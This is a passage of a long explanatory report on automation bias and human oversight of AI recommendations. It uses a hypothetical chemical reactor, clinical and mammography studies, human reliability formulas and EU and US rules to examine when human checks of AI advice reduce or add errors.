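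"The operator must read the independent gauge every ten minutes" is a better constraint because a plant can at least check whether it happens. But it is still a procedure, and Leveson is sceptical of safety that depends on enforcing procedures, remarking that "it does usually guarantee that there is someone to blame". A stronger constraint for UCA-1 is that an automatic trip with its own sensor must stop the feed at a set temperature, whether or not the model gives a warning. Engineers can test the trip, and it works even when the operator is looking elsewhere.

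### Stronger and weaker measures

Safety engineers rank measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. The US military's safety standard lists them from most to least effective, starting with eliminating the hazard, according to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* adds that a project needs a waiver to rely on warnings alone for the two most severe categories of hazard. For an operator acting on an AI recommendation, the order is roughly to remove the hazard, limit what an accepted recommendation can do, make checking easy and independent, and only then warn and train the operator.

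**Removing the hazard.** Suppose engineers found a gentler way to stop the feed that did a tenth of the harm of an abrupt stop. With the invented figures used earlier, an operator who obeyed every warning would lose about 700 units instead of 2,498, even if nobody's trust changed. Operators would also have less reason to hesitate over a correct warning. The engineers would have to check that the gentler stop was still fast enough. The batch reactor in England overheated because its computer held the flows steady, which its designers had intended as the safe response.

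**Designers can limit what an accepted recommendation can do.** Leveson recommends giving controllers several ways to trigger a command that reduces a hazard, and requiring several inputs for a command that increases one. At the reactor, pressing any one of several buttons could stop the feed, while resuming it would require both the operator's command and a cool reading from an independent sensor. This would prevent most cases of UCA-5. Stopping the feed reduces one hazard (H-1) but can cause another (H-2), so the designers have to decide which matters more. Stopping should be easy here because a miss causes 100 times the loss of a needless stop.

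An interlock against one error can cause the opposite one. When an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993, the software's criteria for having landed were not met in time. The automation therefore kept the pilots from braking until it was too late to avoid an embankment beyond the runway. The designers had included this protection to stop the thrust reversers from deploying in flight.

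**Checks should be quick and independent.** Leveson notes that most operators will try to verify an alarm if they have time, so designers should make checking quick. Suppose the operator checks each warning against a gauge that has its own sensor, and stops the feed unless the gauge reads normal. As before, the gauge reads normal in 98% of normal episodes and 5% of overheating ones. Over 100,000 episodes, needless stops would fall from 1,998 to about 40, but the operator would reject about 5 of the 95 correct warnings. The total loss would fall from 2,498 units to about 1,015, provided the check left enough time to act.

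Training can help people use the other measures, but it does not eliminate hazards. Under the military standard, no amount of training or warning lets a project count a hazard as eliminated, according to a presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association. Prompts to confirm an action are similarly weak. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, originally had to enter the treatment settings twice. After they complained, the designers let them confirm the displayed settings by pressing the return key. Leveson recounts that operators soon learned to press it the required number of times without checking the settings carefully.

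### A robot that does not rely on perfect timing

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) shows how an analysis can lead to such requirements. MammoBot is a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during mammography. Staff cannot hold these patients in position because of the radiation. The robot's software estimates the patient's posture and plans the arms' movements, and a radiographer reviews the plan before the robot carries it out.

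The researchers mapped the procedure in eight stages with the help of radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. They looked for technical faults with a method based on guide words such as "early" and "late", then used STPA to look for errors by radiographers and patients. They listed 35 unsafe control actions and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, including overtrust in the automation. Several of the resulting requirements make a badly timed action harmless instead of asking people to time it better:

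| What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The radiographer accepts the posture estimate before the patient is still | The robot assists only after the posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pauses if it becomes unstable |
| The radiographer takes a provisional estimate as final | The system shows when its decisions are provisional, unstable or awaiting confirmation |
| The radiographer triggers the X-ray too early | The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |
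| The procedure resumes on outdated information after an interruption | The system checks the posture, the planned movement and the patient's readiness again |

An X-ray can start only when several conditions are met, while either the patient or the radiographer can stop the robot with a single request. A patient may have to hold an uncomfortable position for longer while the system waits for stability. If its sensors are too strict, the system could also keep the X-ray locked when the patient is ready.

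Some entries recommend vigilance. For radiographers who rely too heavily on the automation while the arms are moving, the design recommendation is "Require active monitoring", and for automation bias it is "Encourage human oversight". The same entries list force limits, alarms and redundant sensors, which will probably be more effective. Another requirement is "multi-step or multi-source confirmation" before safety-critical actions. Adding a second source is much better than adding a second step, because one person can learn to click through both steps automatically.

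The analysis is based on a model of the procedure, and no clinic has used the robot yet. Stefanakos and colleagues present the requirements as a starting point for testing, which will have to show whether the locks work and how radiographers respond to them.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Changes to how people receive advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that such changes had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

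One approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation and, in one version, a confidence score. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing: they had to decide first, click to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

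The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The figures for right advice are calculated from the other two columns, given that a quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | About 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | About 67% | 27% | 57% |

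Cognitive forcing reduced the share of participants who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points when the advice was right, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, cognitive forcing would have lowered their overall accuracy by about four points. It could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does far more harm than ignoring right advice.

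Even with cognitive forcing, participants did much worse on questions where the AI's advice was wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. Cognitive forcing also did not significantly reduce how often people copied a wrong recommendation in full, including the replacement ingredient.

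People who decide before seeing the advice may also hold on to their answers too firmly. This may be one reason participants in Schemmer and colleagues' later experiment rejected so much correct advice, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

A reactor operator who reads the gauges before seeing the model's estimate might anchor on it less, but a 30-second delay would use a third of the time if the operator had only 90 seconds to act.

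### Explanations, confidence and abstention

Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong, using three tasks and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations whether these were right or wrong, so people rejected right advice less often but accepted wrong advice more often.

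Explanations may work better when the AI's answer is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. By this reasoning, a graph of the temperature from an independent sensor would be more useful than a paragraph about the pattern the reactor's model has detected. The operator can check the graph in seconds, and it can support a correct warning as well as expose a false one.

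A plant could also have a second AI model do the checking. Liu and Gao tested language models that used notes from another program to look for security flaws in computer code. False assurances that the code was safe reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. For one model, checking each note in a separate step and showing the model which notes had failed raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. These results concern machines, not people, but they suggest that an automated checker at the reactor should test the absence of a warning at least as carefully as a warning.

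Displaying confidence lets operators treat strong and weak recommendations differently. If they ignore the least certain warnings, they will obey fewer false ones but also ignore some correct ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference. At the reactor, a score could even do harm. An accurate score for a typical warning would be about 4.5%, which many operators would probably take as a reason to let the feed run, although they should stop it at anything above about 1%. The display would need to show this 1% threshold next to the score.

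Models can also abstain when they are uncertain. In the experiment described earlier, this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more conditions. One remedy is to make "unable to judge" look different from "no problem found". Leveson describes a nuclear plant that replaced an analogue alarm display with a digital one. The old display went blank when it failed, but the new one froze, and operators did not immediately realise that the alarms had stopped working. The reactor's model should likewise show continuously that it is running, and give a distinct signal when it cannot assess the temperature. But if it gave that signal too often, operators might start to ignore it.

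### Practice with planted errors

Because the reactor's model misses a case only about once in 20 years, operators have little chance to learn from its misses. A plant could let them practise on simulated errors, such as a rise in temperature that the model fails to flag. With one such exercise a month, operators would see about 240 times as many misses as in real use and would have a reason to keep practising their checks.

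If the exercises included only false warnings, operators would learn to doubt warnings and might then reject correct ones. Exercises in which the warning is correct but looks implausible, for instance because the gauges have not yet moved, could counter this. The experiments above did not test such practice, so its effect on either error at a real plant is uncertain. An exercise on live displays would be dangerous, because an operator might shut down the real reactor in response to a simulated emergency, or mistake a real emergency for an exercise.

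### Dividing the work between people and AI

A different approach is to change which cases people examine and how many people examine them. A Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women tested this (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). In one group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

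The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they first read each image without the system's marks on suspicious areas. The marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, to limit distraction and false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final accuracy results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of cancers and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

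| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support detected more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. The division of work probably helped because it concentrated the second readings where they were most useful. In earlier studies of the same system, 87–90% of the cancers radiologists detected at screening were in examinations with a score of 10.

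Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and its upper end is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had preset as the limit for calling the new procedure no worse. The rates correspond to about 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the other extra detections may be cancers that would have appeared at a later screening, and some may never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity is good evidence that the procedure finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous misses.

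The trial shows that a system can reduce one error without increasing the other, even if individual radiologists' trust in the AI is imperfect. Because it tested the whole procedure, it cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the allocation of readings. It also does not show how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, so results might differ at a centre with less experienced readers.

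The plant could apply this idea to the reactor by calling in a second operator when the model rates the risk as high. An overheating reactor cannot wait for a second opinion as a mammogram can, so this would work only if the model gave its warning early enough.

### Constraints for two of the reactor's unsafe actions

In the design below, the plant reacts to a warning automatically, and the operator's main job is to compare the warning with an independent temperature reading. The letters stand for times that engineers would have to set from the reactor's physics.

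| Constraint | Effect on UCA-2 (ignoring a correct warning) | Effect on UCA-3 (obeying a false warning) |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning, the plant must gradually reduce the feed to a rate that keeps the reactor within its limit for at least *A* minutes | A slow response does less harm | The operator has time to check |
| The display must show a reading from a sensor that the model does not use | The reading can confirm the warning | The reading can expose the mistake |
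| The feed must stop if the operator has not responded within *B* minutes | A distracted operator no longer causes overheating | A distracted operator causes a needless stop |
| A decision to let the feed run must expire after *C* minutes, or sooner if the independent reading rises | A wrong decision does not last | Little effect, unless the operator misses the renewed warning |
| The plant must use the gentler shutdown unless the temperature is above a set value | The reactor may take longer to cool | A needless stop does less harm |

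*B* has to be shorter than *A* by enough time for the shutdown to work. *C* has to be short enough that the reactor cannot pass its limit before the operator decides again. A decision needs an expiry time because the conditions that justified it can change while it is still in force. Leveson recounts that a command to close a bomber's weapons-bay door stayed active for hours while a mechanical block held the door open. When the block came off, the door closed and killed a worker.

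The first and third constraints give the automation some control over the feed, so the analyst must redraw the control structure and examine the automatic actions too. A false warning would now slow production even if the operator handled it perfectly. With the invented figures, this would happen 1,998 times in 100,000 episodes, and the plant might reasonably decide to improve the model first.

The operator's remaining constraint is to compare the warning with the independent reading within *B* minutes and let the feed run only if that reading is normal. Unlike "remain vigilant", this gives an action and a deadline. An operator could still press "let the feed run" out of habit, without looking at the reading. The designers could disable that button unless the independent reading was normal, but then a sensor stuck at a high temperature would force a needless shutdown, even if the operator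 could see from every other instrument that the reactor was fine.

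## How much protection a human check can be credited with

The redesigned reactor still depends on an operator who compares each warning with an independent reading. Before relying on that check, the plant's engineers need to know how much protection it provides. They can bound a loss scenario by limiting its consequence or frequency, or by showing that a safety constraint holds.

A gentler shutdown limits the losses from a needless stop. A lock that keeps the feed off until an independent sensor shows a low enough temperature is a constraint that engineers can test. A human check mainly makes unsafe actions less frequent, so its value depends on how often people fail at it.

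Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests that the safety case for a nuclear plant should depend on AI as little as possible. If engineers limit an AI controller to a few inputs and outputs, they can test it for its intended use and rely on a conventional back-up system to handle its failures. The automatic trip proposed earlier would back up the reactor's operator in the same way, but it cannot prevent a needless stop (UCA-3).

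### Methods with and without probabilities

STPA assigns no probabilities. This is an advantage because a probability for something that has never happened is often a guess, and a low guess gives people an excuse to drop the scenario. But a plant with a limited budget cannot learn from STPA whether a human check halves a risk or cuts it a hundredfold.

Human reliability analysis tries to estimate how much protection a human check provides. In many versions, analysts break a task into steps, give each step a basic probability of error, and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure. If operators misread a warning 1% of the time, and analysts multiply by five for haste and by two for a cluttered display, the estimate becomes 10%. Bye argues that existing methods can still cover AI advisers, because most modern ones start from the person's role rather than the technology.

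*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods for estimating human error. Early ones such as THERP were made for analogue control rooms and cover little of how operators think. Newer ones such as IDHEAS, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cover failures to detect, understand, decide and act, but analysts mostly apply them offline. The paper proposes software that estimates an operator's workload and chance of error in real time. When the risk is too high, the software restricts the AI and requires human approval. This could mean relying on the operator's judgement when the software expects it to be poor.

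An estimate of how often operators catch an AI model's errors may no longer hold after an update changes those errors.

A bow-tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the barriers meant to prevent it on the left, and its consequences and the barriers meant to limit the harm on the right. In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues drew one for clinical decision support, with measures for designers on one side and for use after deployment on the other. They left quantifying how well the measures work to future research.

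The diagram helps show where protection is thin, but it also makes it easy to count the same protection twice. At the reactor, "the model warns" and "the operator stops the feed" might appear as two barriers against overheating. If the operator acts only on warnings, they are one barrier, because the protection fails if either step fails. Process engineers commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. That figure is for responding to a correct alarm and doesn't cover whether the operator would notice that an alarm is wrong or missing.

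The methods suit different jobs. STPA is the best of them for finding scenarios that nobody has thought of. There is little point in estimating a scenario's probability before someone has identified it, but after that a rough estimate is often better than none.

### Ranking a long list

Analysts also complain that STPA produces long lists with no order of importance. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 318 unsafe control actions in planned operations of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. They developed a scoring method and classed 110 of the actions as high priority.

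Each action gets a severity score from 1 to 20, agreed in workshops with a regulator, an air traffic service and companies. The analysts multiply this score by the controller's "impact factor", which ranges from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the aircraft's commander. Separately, experts score each action on five criteria, including how hard it is to detect and whether existing rules already prevent it. A simulation then varies the experts' scores by up to 10% in each of a thousand runs to see which rankings are stable.

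The impact factor suits advice poorly because the person who acts on a recommendation is usually at the bottom of the control structure. A commander's error that kills everyone on board scores 20 × 1 = 20, while a regulator's error that partly disrupts one mission scores 4 × 6 = 24. El Badaoui and colleagues defend the factor on the grounds that a regulator's mistake can affect many operators at once, and the experts' scores may correct this ranking. But the simulation does little to make those scores objective. Experts rate most criteria from 1 to 3, so a disagreement of one step is much larger than 10%, and varying the scores cannot reveal a bias that all the experts share.

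El Badaoui and colleagues also reviewed earlier attempts, which used accident reports, risk priority numbers or Bayesian networks, and found that many lacked objectivity or needed more automation. Some subjectivity seems unavoidable, but a ranking is still useful for deciding what to work on first, as long as nobody treats the lowest-ranked items as safe.

Severity alone would be a misleading guide at the reactor. Letting it overheat during silence (UCA-1) causes 100 times the loss of a needless stop (UCA-3). But under the invented figures used earlier, needless stops are so frequent that they account for 80% of the losses of an operator who always follows the model.

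### When a check adds more errors than it removes

Three quantities determine how a human check changes the number of errors: the model's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that the operator catches, and the share *o* of its correct recommendations that the operator wrongly overrides. This assumes there are only two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

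The model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the operator lets 1 − *c* of those errors through. The model is right in the other 1 − *e*, and the operator spoils a share *o* of them. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time, and the operator catches 40% of its errors and overrides 1% of its correct recommendations. The errors the operator misses come to 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%, and the errors the operator introduces come to 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98%. The total is 2.18%, so the system is slightly worse with the check than without it.

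Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the probability that the operator rejects a wrong recommendation, and *o* is the probability that the operator rejects a right one. With a 2% error rate, the operator has to be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model's error rate falls to 0.5%, the factor rises to 199, so the same operator may start to add errors.

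The formula counts every error equally, which is seldom right. Let *F* be the loss from following a wrong recommendation and *R* the loss from overriding a right one. The expected loss is then

*e*(1 − *c*)*F* + (1 − *e*)*oR*

With the same rates, the check is worth having if *F* is more than about 1.2 times *R*. If *F* is ten times *R*, the check cuts the expected loss by 35%, even though it increases the number of errors.

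At the reactor, how much protection a human check provides depends on what the model has recommended. The model's error rate is almost exactly 2%, but the serious mistake after a warning is to override correct advice, while the serious mistake when there is no warning is to follow wrong advice. The table gives the losses over 100,000 episodes for an operator who catches 40% of errors and overrides 1% of correct advice in both situations.

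| | Operator always follows the model | Operator reviews the advice |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning | 1,998 | 1,294 |
| During silence | 500 | 1,279 |
| Total | 2,498 | 2,573 |

Reviewing warnings is well worthwhile, but reviewing silence does more harm than good. Reviewing silence prevents only two misses and causes 979 needless stops, because the operator stops the feed in 1% of the 97,902 silent episodes at a normal temperature. This operator is 40 times as likely to object when the model is wrong as when it is right. That ratio is more than enough to justify overruling a warning, but overruling silence requires a ratio of about 196. If the operator reviewed only the warnings, the total loss would be 1,794.

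Operators should still watch the gauges when the model is silent, but a plant should measure the two kinds of review separately.

### Do people improve on the model?

In the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who had to think before seeing the AI's advice did better than people without AI, but their error rate was still 43%, compared with 25% for the AI alone.

The pattern is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, like the reactor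 operator's.

The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that a human check always helps. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the experiments mostly measured average performance and did not weight errors by the harm they do. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and models have since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, the unfavourable case is now more common.

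Later results are mixed, and many lack a comparison with the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. These figures show that the AI helped physicians, but not whether physicians using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. The Swedish breast-screening trial also had no AI-only group.

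The 2026 trial of a lung pathology model gives a more favourable estimate of *c*. Pathologists harmfully adopted only one in ten of the model's errors, so they may have caught up to 90% of them. If they caught 90%, they would improve on the model's 2.3% error rate as long as they changed fewer than about 2.1% of its correct predictions to wrong ones.

Stein also reports that, across several clinical studies, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study of biased predictions described earlier, accurate advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, the advice would do more harm than good once more than about a fifth to just over a quarter of it was biased.

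### Why the probabilities do not multiply

An engineer might credit the operator with far too much protection by multiplying the model's miss rate by the operator's. Suppose the reactor's model misses 5% of overheating cases and an operator working alone would miss 20%. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 1% of cases.

Now suppose that three of the model's five percentage points of misses come from a faulty sensor that also supplies the operator's gauge. The operator misses all of those cases and 20% of the rest, so the model and the operator both miss 3.4% of all cases. *c* has fallen from 80% to 32%, although the operator's skill has not changed.

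People and models can also fail on the same cases without sharing a sensor, because some cases are hard for both. Physicians in the primary care experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues often made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions, so their accuracy on ordinary cases would have overstated how many of its errors they could catch.

The advice also changes the judgement of the person checking it. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers using the tool let 61% of its misses through, whereas their unaided performance would have led a hospital to expect 29%.

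Human reliability analysts have long had ways to allow for dependence between failures. THERP, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983, replaces a person's probability of failure *N* with (1 + *N*)/2 when it depends heavily on an earlier failure. For an operator who would miss 20% of cases alone, the formula assumes a miss rate of 60% among the cases the model misses. If the model misses 5% of all cases, both miss 3%. The formula is crude, but its result is much closer to the shared-sensor result than the product of the two separate miss rates is.

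Adding another reviewer may not help much. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume somebody else has checked. A second reviewer helps most if they use different evidence and judge the case before they learn what the model or their colleague concluded.

### Testing the check with planted errors

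The plant can estimate *c* by planting errors in simulated recommendations and counting how many the operator catches. Even a perfect score proves less than one might think. If the operator's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*, provided each is an independent trial. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

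*m* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that operators miss fewer than 1% of errors, the plant must test them on about 300 deliberately introduced errors without a miss. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000. If operators miss one error in 300, the plant can only show that their miss rate is below about 1.6%. An operator who misses only 0.5% of errors, half the permitted rate, would still have just a 22% chance of catching all 300.

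At one exercise a month, testing a single operator on 300 errors would take 25 years. The plant could finish in a year by pooling 25 operators, but the result would be an average, and an operator who misses far more errors than the others could go unnoticed.

The test also has to include correct recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe validating control rooms with realistic scenarios, a broad sample of conditions and close observation of what operators do.

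Realism matters because a test can easily overstate how well operators catch errors. People who know they are being tested look harder, and planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones, which keeps them alert. Operators in a simulator may also have no other work to distract them. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were far better at catching swapped digits than mistakes about the reporting rules, so a test using only swapped digits would have been very misleading.

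Asking operators what they would do is no substitute for observing what they do. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. This would also steadily produce data on *c* and *o*. On a live plant, though, operators would follow some of the bad advice, so collecting the data would itself cause errors.

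### What European and US rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
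- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Human oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate.

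None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended this year. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats human review as a condition for leaving some clinical software unregulated. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), interprets four criteria in US law. Software that meets all four is not a medical device. One criterion is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

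To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what input the software needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure and can cause errors of commission and omission.

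According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with urgent decisions mainly under a different criterion, whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement. The new placement makes more sense, because a physician can have the final say over a recommendation but no time to exercise it. If software fails a criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, just as it already regulates software that analyses medical images.

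The FDA thus gives no credit to a check that the professional has no time to make. The same principle would rule out relying on a reactor operator who needs two minutes to verify a warning but has only ninety seconds.

### A bias with a name but no test

Neither set of rules specifies how many errors a reviewer has to catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. People also often disagree about what the right decision would have been, for example when judging whether a hiring decision was fair. A provider might add a warning to users about automation bias and consider the duty fulfilled.

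They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. It places the duty on the provider, but the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) controls workload, training and staffing, which can all contribute to the bias. The Act does require deployers to assign competent, trained and supported people, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making them aware of the bias.

The Act does not mention undertrust. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore encourage people to override too much, which would raise *o*. The duty to help people understand a system's capacities could cover undertrust, but a provider worried about fines has a clearer incentive to prevent overtrust.

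Complying with the Act may not establish that a human made the decision. Under EU data protection law, the Court of Justice has looked at whether the final decision was based decisively on an automated result, even where a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated after the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties. A reviewer who approves everything would then give little legal or practical protection.

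There is no ready-made test of how much protection a human check gives. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance methods cannot easily handle requirements such as awareness of automation bias.

The usual reply is that a law covering everything from hiring to medical devices should not set a single test, and that technical standards can supply the detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too costly to require everywhere.

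A draft European standard on human oversight partly addresses this question. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version from Germany's standards body, DIN, has separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", as well as clauses on reaction time, overload and, for biometric identification, the independence of reviewers. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

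The draft weakens the criticism but does not yet resolve it. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Meanwhile, organisations have to rely on non-binding advice such as the guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

The value of a clause on testing also depends on the test. A questionnaire about automation bias would only show whether people know the term. A useful test would give the people who will do the job both correct advice and realistic errors, under their actual time limits and workload, and report how many of each they reject. The acceptable rates could differ between a hospital and a chemical plant, so a standard could require the measurement without setting a single pass mark.
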